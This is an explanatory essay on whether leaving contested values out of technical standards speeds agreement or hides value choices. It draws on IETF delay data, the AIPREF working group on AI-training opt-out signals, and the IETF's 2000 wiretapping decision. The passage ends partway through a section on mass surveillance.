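# Does leaving contested values out of technical safety standards help or harm?

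## What it means to leave values out of a safety standard

A technical standard sets out rules, tests or characteristics for repeated use, so that products from different makers fit together or meet the same requirements. Standards bodies write and approve standards by consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, though not necessarily unanimity. Their committee members often disagree about more than engineering. A standard for cameras that recognise faces raises questions about surveillance, and one for self-driving cars raises the question of how much danger to pedestrians is acceptable. The affected parties can reasonably disagree about what is good or fair in such cases, and these contested values can deadlock a committee that agrees on nearly everything else. Committees often respond by leaving those values out of the standard.

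Defenders of leaving contested values out of a safety standard say it lets people with incompatible politics finish a useful document. Critics reply that someone still has to choose the number, the definition or the default setting, and that few people watch that choice once the committee is no longer debating the values behind it. Each side may be right about some standards.

### Four bodies and how they reach agreement

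The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the protocols that carry internet traffic. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals, not as delegates of a company or country. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains that the IETF does not vote, partly because it has no members and so no clear way to decide who could vote. A chair may instead ask each side to hum to gauge opinion. The chair can then declare "rough consensus" if the group has truly considered each technical objection and has either answered it or judged the trade-off worth making. Resnick argues that even five people in favour and a hundred against might amount to rough consensus. IETF standards have no legal force of their own, but they matter because manufacturers build them into products, and equipment that departs from them may not connect to other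 manufacturers' equipment.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with 194 member states, and companies and universities can also join its work. Its standards arm, ITU-T, runs study groups that seek consensus among participants and publish the results as "Recommendations". Governments have more say on subjects that involve regulation. A Recommendation is voluntary until a country writes it into law.

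The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, publishes many standards, including those behind Wi-Fi. Its working groups consist of individuals or, for some projects, of companies and other organisations with one vote each. A separate group then votes on the finished draft. At least 75 per cent of the ballots must be returned, and at least 75 per cent of the votes, excluding abstentions, must be in favour. A standards board checks that the working group followed the procedure. Adoption depends mostly on buyers and certifiers, and sometimes on a regulator who cites the standard.

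The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has 167 national standards bodies as members and shares its procedures with the IEC, a sister organisation for electrical technology. Under their rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists. If someone declares sustained opposition, the leadership also decides whose interests count. The committee must try in good faith to resolve the opposition, but opponents have no veto. The national bodies then vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO standards are voluntary, but a World Trade Organization agreement encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, and legislators can cite them. In the European Union, a standard written to support the AI Act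 can give a company a presumption of compliance with that law.

The IETF and ISO rules also limit which kinds of objection count. An IETF chair weighs technical issues. ISO/IEC discard a negative vote on a draft if it has no technical comment, so a national body that thinks a standard will make surveillance easier has to state its objection in technical terms. But when an ISO committee votes on whether to start a project, a negative vote needs only a written justification, and the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the justification is good. An objection about values therefore has its best chance at the start, when little of the standard has been written and the objector knows little about what it will contain.

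### Connecting things and limiting harm

Many standards exist to make things fit together. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on interviews with 50 experts, gives the example of railway gauge, since a train can't use a route whose tracks have different widths. It distinguishes these standards from those that deal with externalities, the effects of one party's conduct on others, such as pollution. Companies adopt a connecting standard with little prompting because it opens more of the market to them. They usually need pressure from the law, from customers who demand a certificate, or from concern about their reputation to adopt a standard that limits harm to others. For AI, Roberts and Ziosi find comparatively little demand for technical connecting standards. Much of the effort has gone into safety, ethics and common rules across borders.

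The difference between safety and compatibility standards matters a good deal for contested values, although official categories can blur it. ISO/IEC (2006), for instance, put safety and compatibility in a single group when sorting standards by purpose. Almost any railway gauge will do if everyone uses it. Railway companies may still fight over the choice, because a company that has already laid track at the winning width saves the cost of relaying it. This is distributional conflict, disagreement that arises because different outcomes benefit different participants, and most of those participants can speak for themselves in the committee. When a committee sets a limit on harm, however, the people who would suffer the harm are often absent, and a limit does not become equally good for everyone merely because everyone has adopted it.

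### What "safe" means in a standard

The central definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, usually known as Guide 51. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a particular context, "based on the current values of society". Because the definition of safety depends on these values, no committee can call a product safe in this sense on engineering grounds alone.

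An earlier edition of the guide, ISO/IEC (1990), defined safety as freedom from "unacceptable risk of harm", which raises the question of who decides what is acceptable. The 1999 edition tied tolerable risk to society's current values, according to Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary. Another entry, Electropedia's *safety* (2023), applies the idea to systems that store electrical energy and adds that intolerable risk "should be defined case by case", without specifying who should define it.

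Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, a committee may consider society's values, the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands that the product must meet, and factors such as cost effectiveness. The guide gives no weights for these and no method for finding out what society's values are. Considering those values is also in tension with the 2024 edition of ISO/IEC's procedures, in which they committed themselves to standards that rest on objective information "and not on subjective judgments". A committee can try to reconcile the two texts by reporting society's values as a fact rather than taking a position on them. But ISO has members in 167 countries, whose populations do not all accept the same risks, so someone on the committee will end up estimating what society's values are.

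ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises drafters to write requirements that a tester can verify, such as a stopping distance of "x metres" for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h. The x is a value-laden parameter, meaning a definition, threshold, weight, baseline or default whose setting favours some interests or harms over others. A shorter distance may mean more expensive brakes and fewer injured bystanders. Engineers can measure what each value of x would cost and how many people it would spare from injury, but those measurements don't determine which value to choose.

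### Four ways to leave a value out

Exclusion, leaving a contested value out of a standard, takes four forms.

- Silence. The document does not take the matter up. ITU standards on AI concentrate on its use in networks, and Roberts and Ziosi find fairness mentioned only in passing, in standards for particular sectors such as health.
- A scope rule. The body declares a subject out of bounds, as the IETF (2000) did when it decided not to consider requirements for wiretapping in its standards work.
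- Leaving the setting to the user. Under ISO 14971, a risk-management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer assesses the risks and sets the criteria for accepting them.
- Leaving the matter to another body. ISO/IEC hold that regulation and public policy are the business of governments and treaty organisations.

The forms overlap. The IETF's wiretapping decision is a scope rule, but it also points to other bodies, because the IETF argued that those with authority over a single jurisdiction were more appropriate for the task. Anyone who reads a scope rule can see that the committee declined to make a choice, whereas silence gives an outsider no sign that there was a choice to make. Leaving a setting to users seems the most respectful option, but many users never change the settings they receive. The technical default, meaning what a system or test does when nobody makes an explicit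 choice, then determines what happens. A committee that leaves a question to another body has no guarantee that the other body will take it up.

### The case for exclusion

"Incompletely Theorized Agreements", a 1995 article by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is about judges, but its argument also applies to safety standards. People who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on a particular result or a modest rule, each for their own reasons. In one of Sunstein's examples, people support protecting endangered species because they believe humans have duties to nature, because they care about stable ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. If they had to settle which reason was correct, they might lose the law they all want. Leaving the reasons out is also kinder to people who lose a decision, because they aren't officially told that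 their deepest convictions are wrong.

Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, went further than Sunstein in "Gag Rules or the Politics of Omission" (1988). He considered groups that avoid a whole subject, rather than just keeping quiet about their reasons as Sunstein's parties do. Discussing some bitter disputes can wreck cooperation on everything else, so the members of a group may all gain by agreeing not to raise them. His best-known case is the United States House of Representatives, which from 1836 to 1844 refused to take up petitions against slavery. Holmes knew this was an uncomfortable example. A gag rule seldom treats both sides alike, and this one favoured the side that wanted no change, while enslaved people, who had the most at stake, had no vote in the House.

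Sunstein's argument also supports excluding fewer values than it might seem to. In his model case, people agree on something concrete and leave the theory open. A committee does this when it sets the stopping distance at ten metres even though its members privately disagree about why. A committee that tells manufacturers to reduce risk "to a tolerable level" does the reverse, because its members accept an abstraction without agreeing on what it requires. Sunstein recognised this pattern too, observing that people who favour racial equality may still disagree about affirmative action. Such an agreement postpones the dispute until someone has to apply the wording.

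### The case against exclusion

The opposing argument starts in the philosophy of science. In "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compared two claims: that a drug does not contain a toxic ingredient in a lethal quantity, and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. It would be reckless to accept the first claim on evidence that would be enough for the second. Philosophers call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. It applies to any standard with a pass mark, since the right mark depends on how bad it is to pass a dangerous product compared with failing a harmless one.

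Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept anything. They can report a probability and let whoever has to act decide whether it is high enough. Applied to standards, this is an argument for leaving the threshold to the user. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 already accepts the claim that it is 0.9, on evidence that could mislead.

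Heather Douglas developed that answer in "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000). She showed that the problem arises well before the final verdict, when researchers choose a significance level, classify evidence and choose a model to interpret it. Her main case was research on whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, in which pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes overregulation more likely, while leaving them out makes it more likely that a real danger goes unnoticed. Any probability reported later already reflects such choices. Her argument gives values no role where an error would have no foreseeable effect beyond the research itself, and by the same reasoning plenty of parameters in technical standards are probably as free of value judgments as they look.

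*Can AI Standards Have Politics?*, by the legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman, applies this criticism to AI. She argues that standards tempt policymakers because they seem to offer a neutral approach in a field full of moral disagreement. From examples in the European Union, China and the United States, she concludes that standards are "neither objective nor neutral", since particular people make them in particular institutions, under political and economic pressure. She adds that standards work as soft law, meaning rules that guide conduct without legal compulsion, partly because people take them to be the single best formula everywhere. Openly admitting the value choices may therefore make standards less useful. If so, part of the benefit of leaving values out comes from making standards look neutral.

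### Two claims and what would test them

Two claims in this dispute can be tested against the record of actual standards. One is the speed claim, that leaving a contested value out helps a committee agree sooner. Evidence for it would include a project that stalled over a value, dropped it and then finished, or comparable projects that moved faster without such a dispute than with one. The claim would be weaker if committees excluded the value and were late anyway, if the dispute returned at a later stage, or if a committee addressed the value and still finished in good time. Dates alone prove little, because committees tend to exclude a subject when they are already in trouble, and a slow project might have been even slower had it kept the subject. Patents and engineering problems also cause delays.

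The displacement claim is that exclusion moves the value choice into definitions, thresholds and defaults, where few people see it. These two parts need separate evidence. Showing that the choice moved requires naming the parameter, showing that different settings favour different people, and finding out who set it. Showing that the choice became hard to see requires looking for a public record of the reasons. Guide 51 is weak on this point, since ISO/IEC say only that a committee "should consider creating a brief history or rationale" for its decisions. The claim fails where no parameter depends on the excluded value, or where a legislature or regulator publicly settled the question. If a committee publishes the number with its reasons, the choice may have moved, but it is not hidden.

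## Conflict and delay at the IETF, from the 1990s to AI training preferences

Testing the speed claim requires data on how long committees take and what slows them down. The IETF's public archives of drafts and mailing lists are a good source, and the economist Timothy Simcoe has used them to estimate how much conflict among participants delays a standard.

Twenty-one people attended the first IETF meeting in 1986. By 2001, meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, according to Simcoe's *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006). IETF standards began to take longer during the 1990s, when companies were moving onto the internet. The timing alone didn't prove that commerce caused the delay, since the committees had also grown and the technology may have become harder. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010), Simcoe worked out how commercial conflict could cause delay and tested the idea on a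 decade of IETF drafts.

### Why committees hold out

In Simcoe's model, each of the k + 1 members of a committee sponsors a proposal, and only one proposal can become the standard. Proposals differ in quality, q, and every member gains from a better standard. The sponsor of the winning proposal also gets a private benefit of size ω. For example, a company with patents on the winning design can collect licence fees, and one that already sells products built around that design avoids the cost of changing them.

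Each round of talks costs each member c. Members try to improve their designs, and the one with the best design makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The offer may include a concession to each of the k other members, such as a cheap patent licence or a technical compromise. Each concession costs the winner b but is worth only γb to the member who receives it, where γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is low, most of what the winner gives up is lost. The standard's value to a member is π(q, 1; ω) if that member's proposal wins and π(q, 0; ω) if it doesn't. If everyone accepts the offer, the winner therefore ends up with π(q, 1; ω) − kb and each of the others with π(q, 0; ω) + γb. If anyone refuses, the committee holds another round.

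Some waiting is worthwhile because designs improve over time. The members accept a proposal once its quality reaches a minimum, q*. At that level, the expected gain from another round equals what they would lose by taking part and getting the standard later. Conflict pushes q* too high only if the members also lose something by compromising.

In a simple example, two companies each expect to end up with 7 if they keep talking. If winning brings no private benefit (ω = 0) and the best design is worth 8 to each of them, they accept it at once. If the design instead gives its sponsor 10 and the other company 6, the other company refuses, because 6 is less than 7. When concessions keep their full value (γ = 1), the sponsor can hand over 1, which leaves 9 and 7, and they agree. When only a fifth of the value survives (γ = 0.2), the sponsor has to give up 5 to make the other company 1 better off.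 That would leave the sponsor with 5, less than the 7 it expects from waiting, so the talks continue even though the design is worth 16 in total and waiting is worth only 14.

The model predicts that delay will usually grow with the private benefit of winning and shrink as concessions become easier. It also predicts that the private benefit will affect delay most where concessions are difficult. Simcoe simplifies consensus to unanimity, but the IETF needs only rough consensus, so a single company may have less power to delay a real working group than it has in the model.

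### A comparison group without the fight

Committees with more companies in them may also have taken on harder engineering, which would slow them down even without conflict. Simcoe therefore needed documents that went through the same engineering and review but gave companies little to fight over. The IETF publishes its documents as Requests for Comments (RFCs), and some of them fit this description. RFCs on the "standards track" carry the IETF's endorsement, while those labeled Informational or Experimental come out of the same working groups and publication process without it. Nobody has to comply with an unendorsed document, so a company has little reason to delay it.

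In simplified form, Simcoe estimated this equation:

T = αI + βD + τ(D × I) + controls

T is the number of days from a draft's first submission to its final revision. I is 1 for a standards-track document and 0 for an unendorsed one, and D measures conflict. The coefficient β measures delay from anything that accompanies conflict and affects both kinds of document, such as difficult technology. The coefficient τ measures the additional delay that accompanies conflict only in standards-track documents, which Simcoe attributes to the fight over who wins.

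Nobody can observe conflict directly, so Simcoe used a proxy nicknamed the "suit-to-beard ratio", which is the share of email domains on a working group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net during the previous year. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from roughly 50 per cent in 1993 to more than 80 per cent by 2001.

IETF working groups received 3,521 drafts between 1993 and 2003. Simcoe studied the 2,601 that were revised at least once, which came from 249 working groups. Of these, 1,053 became Proposed Standards (the first level of the standards track), 553 were published without endorsement, and 933 expired. Proposed Standards took an average of 774 days, and unendorsed documents took 595.

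### How much delay Simcoe found

Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with 7.8 more days of delay for a standards-track document than for an unendorsed one. The private-sector share rose by about 30 points during the period, so Simcoe estimates a total delay of roughly eight months for a typical standard. The table shows how the estimate varies with the method, and its last column multiplies each estimate by 30.

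| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison of endorsed and unendorsed RFCs | 7.8 | 234 |
| Only RFCs with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Similar RFCs, compared within working groups | 5.4 | 162 |
| Correction for drafts that change track | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards-track RFCs alone | 4.2 | 126 |

The correction for changing track is needed because authors who meet fierce resistance can give up on endorsement and publish their draft as Informational, which would put some of the most fiercely disputed drafts into the comparison group. Simcoe therefore inferred each draft's intended track from the wording of its first version, since drafts meant as standards tend to contain formal requirements such as "MUST". This raises the estimate to 12.3 days, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 24.

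The eight-month figure also depends on the assumption that, without conflict, endorsed standards would have sped up as much as unendorsed documents did. In the main comparison, unendorsed documents came out about 3 days sooner for each extra point of private-sector participation, which accounts for a good part of the 7.8-day gap. Standards-track documents themselves slowed by only 4 or 5 days per point, or a little over four months for the whole rise in participation.

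Conflict delayed standards most where companies were bringing out new products. The estimated effect ranged from nothing to nearly 12 days a point across the IETF's technical areas, and was largest for applications and the transport protocols just beneath them. A group working on instant messaging, for instance, received rival proposals from Microsoft and AOL, which were already fighting over the market. The effect was smaller lower in the network, where the main protocols were in place before the companies arrived.

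Standards with academic or non-profit authors took another 3 to 6 months. Simcoe suggests that these authors have less to trade. A large company active in many committees can concede a point in one in return for a concession in another, but a university researcher usually works on one or two standards. The main estimate of about five months falls to three when Simcoe compares documents within the same working group, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

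The *American Economic Review* published a revised version, *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012). Its abstract again links the slowdown between 1993 and 2003 to distributional conflict, but doesn't give a number of days. The link to conflict is therefore firmer than the exact figure of 7.8 days, which comes from the 2010 version.

### From commercial conflict to moral disagreement

Simcoe used .com email addresses to measure commercial conflict, but they don't show whether their owners object to surveillance. A committee that argues about privacy or fairness may behave differently. In the model, everyone gains from a better standard, and members hold out because they want their own design to win. Someone who thinks a technology should not exist gains nothing from a better version of it, and a cheap patent licence won't change that person's mind, so moral disputes could take longer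 than commercial ones. But a chair may find moral objections easier to set aside than technical ones, which the IETF requires groups to answer.

The result for academic and non-profit authors suggests that principle may play a role. Simcoe says that they may be less able "(or willing)" to make concessions, and unwillingness could come from conviction, but the data don't distinguish inability from unwillingness. The study supports the general idea that conflict slows a consensus body, but it gives no estimate of how much time a committee saves by dropping a question about values.

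Working groups can get around a dispute by publishing a document without endorsement. Simcoe notes that they do this for ideas that are too preliminary or too controversial to become standards. This doesn't always save much time. One protocol, which lets computers on a local network find each other by name, went through 48 revisions as an intended standard before it came out as an Informational document.

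The IETF has become slower since Simcoe's data end. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) found that the average RFC published in 2001 took 469 days from first draft to publication, while the average one published in 2020 took 1,170. Newer RFCs also went through more drafts, cited more documents and contained more requirements, so growing complexity probably explains part of the increase. These figures aren't directly comparable with Simcoe's, which measure time only to the final revision and cover only working-group drafts. *Analysing Internet Standards Data* (Perkins, Castro and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that informal negotiation and control over agendas are hard to see in the archives.

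### A working group for AI preferences

The IETF's AI Preferences working group, AIPREF, has argued mostly about what website owners should be able to refuse. Many websites have a file called robots.txt that specifies which pages crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, may visit. Website owners cannot use the file to state what a company may do with a page after fetching it. Most publishers did not expect anyone to train AI models on their pages, according to the Internet Architecture Board's report on a September 2024 workshop. As a result, according to an IETF account quoted by the Dutch web accessibility specialist Hidde de Vries, publishers lose confidence that AI companies will respect their wishes, and they start blocking network addresses.

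Under its charter, published on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, AIPREF is to produce a vocabulary of preferences, a way to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling preferences that conflict. The charter excludes four subjects: technical enforcement, protocols for checking a crawler's identity or authorisation, registries of preferences, and audits or other transparency measures for AI training. The IETF had used scope rules to exclude subjects before, notably wiretapping. Website owners will be able to state their preferences in a standard form, but the standard will not give them a way to check whether anyone has respected those preferences. The boundary caused difficulty from the start. In December 2024, while the steering group was reviewing the draft charter, one comment in the IETF record asked whether a topic was now "both in scope and out of scope".

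The charter took effect on 7 January 2025 and gave the group until the end of August to send its main documents to the steering group. The group first met in Bangkok in March, then for three days in Brussels in April, as its chairs, Krishnan and Nottingham (2025), explained in *IETF setting standards for AI preferences*. It met in Madrid in July. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away a large archive of web pages, had taken part since before the charter and found the Madrid session "productive and quite encouraging".

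### What counts as training, search or AI use

The optimism faded after Madrid, when several vocal participants attacked a proposed category called "ai-use" as too broad, according to Open Future (2026), a European think tank. They wanted the first version of the vocabulary to cover only model training. The chairs replied that preferences about inference, the stage at which a trained model produces answers, were within scope because the charter referred to AI "development, deployment, and use".

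In September 2025 the chairs issued a last call, the final request for objections before a group sends a document onward. The draft vocabulary at that point was Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2025). The IETF had reported in June that the group was almost finished, and it later admitted that it had not anticipated the response. Several participants objected to the whole approach. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) reports their argument that AI is "a technique, not a purpose". On this view, refusing AI would be like refusing to let anyone process a page with Python. Search engines already use AI at many stages, as do translation and accessibility tools, so a publisher who refused all AI could lose readers without meaning to.

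The technical objection was sound, and it also changed what publishers could refuse. After a meeting in Zürich, the editors proposed three categories based on purpose. "Foundation model production" meant training or fine-tuning a large general-purpose model. "AI output" meant using a page in an AI system that generates answers for users. "Search" was a narrower kind of AI output, in which the result had to link to the source and could represent the page only with verbatim excerpts.

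The word "verbatim" in that last definition is a value-laden parameter. It lets a publisher refuse AI summaries and still appear in search results. If the word were removed, a search company could treat its summaries as part of search, and a publisher would have to accept them or disappear from the results. Publishers who depend on advertising need readers to visit their sites, so the wording could be worth a lot of money to them. It also affects readers, some of whom prefer a summary to a list of links.

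On 23 September 2025, the group's area director, Mike Bishop, moved both deadlines from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the IETF's history of the group. Minutes from the IETF (2026) show that Mark Nottingham told a meeting in March that "AI output", one of the new categories, had seemed promising in Zürich but had since drawn criticism. Some participants feared that publishers who refused training would drop out of search results, and some saw an imbalance of power. Nottingham said that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them. The chairs had taken "a lot of the contentious terms" out of the vocabulary and were trying to finish what they called a minimum viable product. An IETF summary confirms that the chairs were cutting back disputed terms to get a solid technical base after the last call failed to produce consensus.

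By late April only two categories remained, training and search, according to the blog post *What "Search" Means Is a Governance Decision* (Astral, 2026). The August deadline passed too. In early November the group was close to settling its definition of training, although some wording was still open, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026). Alissa Cooper once chaired the IETF and now directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy. The group had also mostly agreed on search, provisionally and after a more heated argument. It was still arguing about a broader category, variously called "AI use", "inference" or "grounding". Grounding means giving a model fresh web pages to draw on when it answers a question.

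### A proposal for training only

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a much narrower proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. In a robots.txt file, each group of rules begins with the name of the crawler it applies to. The proposal would put a code word for a purpose, such as training, in place of that name. The file format stays the same, so many existing crawlers could read the new instruction with little change. A site owner could refuse training by every participating company in a few lines, without maintaining a growing list of crawler names.

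One of the working group's own drafts already had a similar mechanism, and Kelley's proposal borrows the group's definition of training. But Kelley's draft has a much lower official status. The working group has adopted its vocabulary and attachment drafts, which means there was rough consensus to pursue those approaches. Anyone can submit an individual draft like Kelley's, and the IETF says on the draft's page that it has "no formal standing" in the standards process.

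It had stronger commercial backing than the working group did. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all said they would support the signal, and Cooper reports that they have committed to do so by 2027. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI describes the effort as voluntary and promises to introduce the signal "in the coming months", alongside its existing crawler controls. Schwartz (2026) reported Google's decision in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* on the day the draft appeared. The companies' timetables differ, and publishers have to rely on the companies to keep their word, as Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

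### Whether narrowing brought speed

AIPREF's charter excluded enforcement and audits, and the group still missed its first deadline. The disputes that delayed the group were about categories, and it would probably have needed even longer if it had also had to agree on how to police AI companies. The schedule was also ambitious. By early December 2026, AIPREF had existed for about 700 days, far more than the eight months it was given but well below the 1,170 days that an average RFC took in 2020.

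Since the cuts of early 2026, the group has come close to agreement on training and search, perhaps because it had fewer terms to discuss. But the broader category soon came back, because many participants cared about it more than about anything that remained.

Kelley's draft looks like better evidence for the speed claim, because it left out search and AI answers and four of the most important companies backed it almost at once. But other things could explain how quickly they did so. The companies had presumably made up their minds before the draft appeared, since their announcements came so soon afterward. They didn't need agreement from publishers, archives or civil-liberties groups, and they could use a definition of training that a much larger group had spent nearly two years working on. So far the four companies have only made promises, and the proposal has yet to go through the process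 that slowed AIPREF down.

AIPREF could have tried the narrow approach in the summer of 2025, when some participants asked for a vocabulary limited to training. It might have finished earlier, but the group was still arguing over some of the wording of its training definition more than a year later, so even that version could have missed its deadline. A training-only standard would also have given the critics of "ai-use" what they wanted without addressing some publishers' worries about AI answers.

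### What happens to the uses left out

Under robots.txt, a crawler may fetch any page that no rule forbids. A site owner who adds only the new training signal has expressed no preference about search or AI answers. That isn't consent, but crawlers the owner hasn't blocked can still fetch the pages, and each company decides what to do with them. Where a company runs separate crawlers for separate purposes, owners can still block them individually by name, though the new signal was supposed to remove that chore.

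The technical default also matters for training because a site that does nothing has not opted out, and plenty of small sites will probably do nothing. Some owners now opt out of AI use at Microsoft with two older settings, NoArchive and NoCache. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that those settings will stop working for this purpose on 1 March 2027, so owners who don't switch to another control will lose their opt-out.

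The signal won't mean exactly the same thing at every company either. Rijo reports that at Google it will also cover grounding for Gemini, the company's AI model. A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of training but let Gemini consult and cite them can't express that to Google with this signal alone. Southern (2026), in *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*, likewise found that the companies were handling the opt-out differently. The displacement claim holds up fairly well here, because AIPREF could not agree on a category for AI answers and at least one company has now decided for itself how the signal applies to them. The companies announced their plans publicly, but a site owner who copies the new lines into a file may not realise how much they cover.

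Publishers have good reason to want more than a signal about AI training, because an AI answer that replaces a visit to their site costs them advertising revenue whether or not the model trained on their articles. Cooper thinks Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the entire web search market, missed a chance to make it simple for a site to declare "search: yes; AI training: no". The AIPREF vocabulary already had a definition of search that they could have used.

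People who run crawlers for other purposes see a danger in giving site owners more ways to refuse. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, Tori Noble (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group, points out that journalists, security researchers and the Internet Archive all depend on automated access to public pages. She accepts that AI crawlers can overload websites and that AI summaries may take away their readers. But she thinks preference signals would give site owners a veto over many valuable uses of the web, and she would rather keep IETF protocols neutral and open. Her argument is strongest against the broad categories, because a refusal of all AI use could also cover an accessibility tool or a researcher's search program. However, the default without preference signals favours whoever runs the crawlers.

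Although the signal is voluntary, Noble warns that preferences in robots.txt could become legally binding in some jurisdictions, which would make the definitions matter more. In the European Union, most of the largest American and European AI companies have signed a code of practice under the AI Act that commits them to respect machine-readable preferences, and Cooper says that work on the code helped prompt AIPREF. A publisher who can state a preference about training but not about AI answers may therefore have a stronger claim over the use of its work in training than in answers.

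Some participants have also asked whether competition law is relevant. The chairs answered on 25 November 2026 in a message to the mailing list, Nottingham's *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* (2026). They said that the working group was not a venue for "debating market structure" and that they would treat sustained argument about antitrust as disruptive. They added that participants may still state briefly that competition rules prevent them from joining a discussion, and that anyone with a legal concern should take it to the IETF's lawyers.

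## How the IETF handled wiretapping, encryption and device tracking

The IETF faced a sharper dispute about scope in 1999, when telephone companies were starting to carry calls over the internet. Many countries required these companies to help the police listen in, and manufacturers built wiretapping features into telephone equipment. One IETF working group was designing a protocol for the separate parts of a telephone switch, and some of its participants asked whether to add similar features. The IETF had never standardised wiretapping features, so its leaders put the question to the whole organisation instead of leaving it to the working group.

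The IETF's leaders opened the debate with a message asking whether they could leave wiretapping to another standards organisation, and whether that would weaken their control over their own standards. They also asked whether the IETF should do the work itself because it could do it more securely. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on the question, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Many opposed wiretapping features and very few spoke strongly in favour, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands.

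The IETF took four months and thousands of messages to decide not to consider wiretapping requirements in its standards work, according to a February 2000 Wired article quoted by ICIR, an internet research centre in California. The IETF published the decision as RFC 2804 in May 2000.

### Why the IETF took no moral position

The IETF argued that national bodies were better placed to deal with national laws, but it also gave technical reasons for refusing. A wiretap has to work without the sender noticing, so a system that allows one can ensure privacy only when nobody is using the wiretap. In an encrypted conference call, for example, the designers would have to hide from participants who else had the keys. Adding a wiretap would also make a protocol more complex, and complexity tends to create security flaws even if nobody ever uses the wiretap.

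The IETF declined to judge whether wiretapping was right or wrong. Its participants disagreed, and it pointed out that nobody can detect the morality of an act "on the wire". But it still had to decide whether to add wiretapping features, and its decision favoured people who wanted secure communications over police forces that wanted easier access. In the document explaining its position, the IETF also endorsed strong cryptography and called for connections "as free from security loopholes as possible", presenting a preference for privacy as a preference for good engineering.

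The engineering argument was serious. In 2004 and 2005, intruders at Vodafone Greece used interception software in the company's telephone exchanges to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. But the IETF's refusal did not make wiretapping difficult in general. The IETF acknowledged that anyone with access to the network could use standard diagnostic functions to copy unencrypted traffic between two fixed points.

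Leaving out wiretapping probably helped the IETF finish the disputed telephone protocol sooner. The protocol's description fits Megaco, which the IETF developed with the ITU and published in November 2000, six months after the policy. Designing a wiretapping feature to suit many countries' laws would surely have added work. The policy also meant that later working groups didn't have to repeat the whole argument, although people still proposed similar things under other names.

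### Where the interception work went

Telephone standards bodies were already working on interception, so the IETF mostly left the work to them. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a specification of what law enforcement agencies require. 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile network standards, specified how operators should hand intercepted communications over to those agencies. *Policy strategies for value-based technology standards* (Andersdotter and Olejnik, 2021) points out that legislators have not regulated the technical details of interception. Law enforcement agencies influence those details by taking part in the standards work. ETSI and 3GPP work through member organisations, so ordinary internet users have less influence there than at the IETF.

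Equipment makers also had to meet their customers' legal obligations. Cisco described its solution in *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (RFC 3924; Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004). Fred Baker had chaired the IETF when it adopted its wiretapping policy.

In Cisco's design, an agency takes a warrant or court order to an internet provider. Authorised staff enter the target's details into a "mediation device", which configures a router near the target to copy the target's packets. The router sends the copies to the mediation device, which puts them into the format the country requires and passes them to the agency. The original packets follow their normal route, so the target shouldn't notice anything.

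Baker and colleagues therefore had to make choices that the IETF had avoided. Under their design, a provider that has encrypted the traffic itself and holds the keys should decrypt it or give the agency the keys. Each intercept has a timer and stops unless the mediation device renews it, so that a fault can't keep a wiretap running after its authorisation has expired. They didn't specify how long the timer should run, although a long setting exposes the target to more unauthorised monitoring and a short one makes the police more likely to lose a legitimate intercept.

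The choice had moved outside the IETF, but Cisco had not hidden it. The IETF's steering group attached a note disclaiming any knowledge of the design's fitness for any purpose and pointing readers to the 2000 policy. That policy had also encouraged companies to describe wiretapping mechanisms openly so that others could check them. In 2010 Tom Cross, a security researcher at IBM, checked Cisco's design and described ways an outsider might start an intercept without authorisation.

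### Calling mass surveillance an attack

The IETF's 2000 definition of wiretapping required a deliberate target. It explicitly excluded random monitoring of a large population, unless someone then filtered the results to find information about a smaller group. The definition therefore left out much of the large-scale government surveillance that became controversial in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about it.

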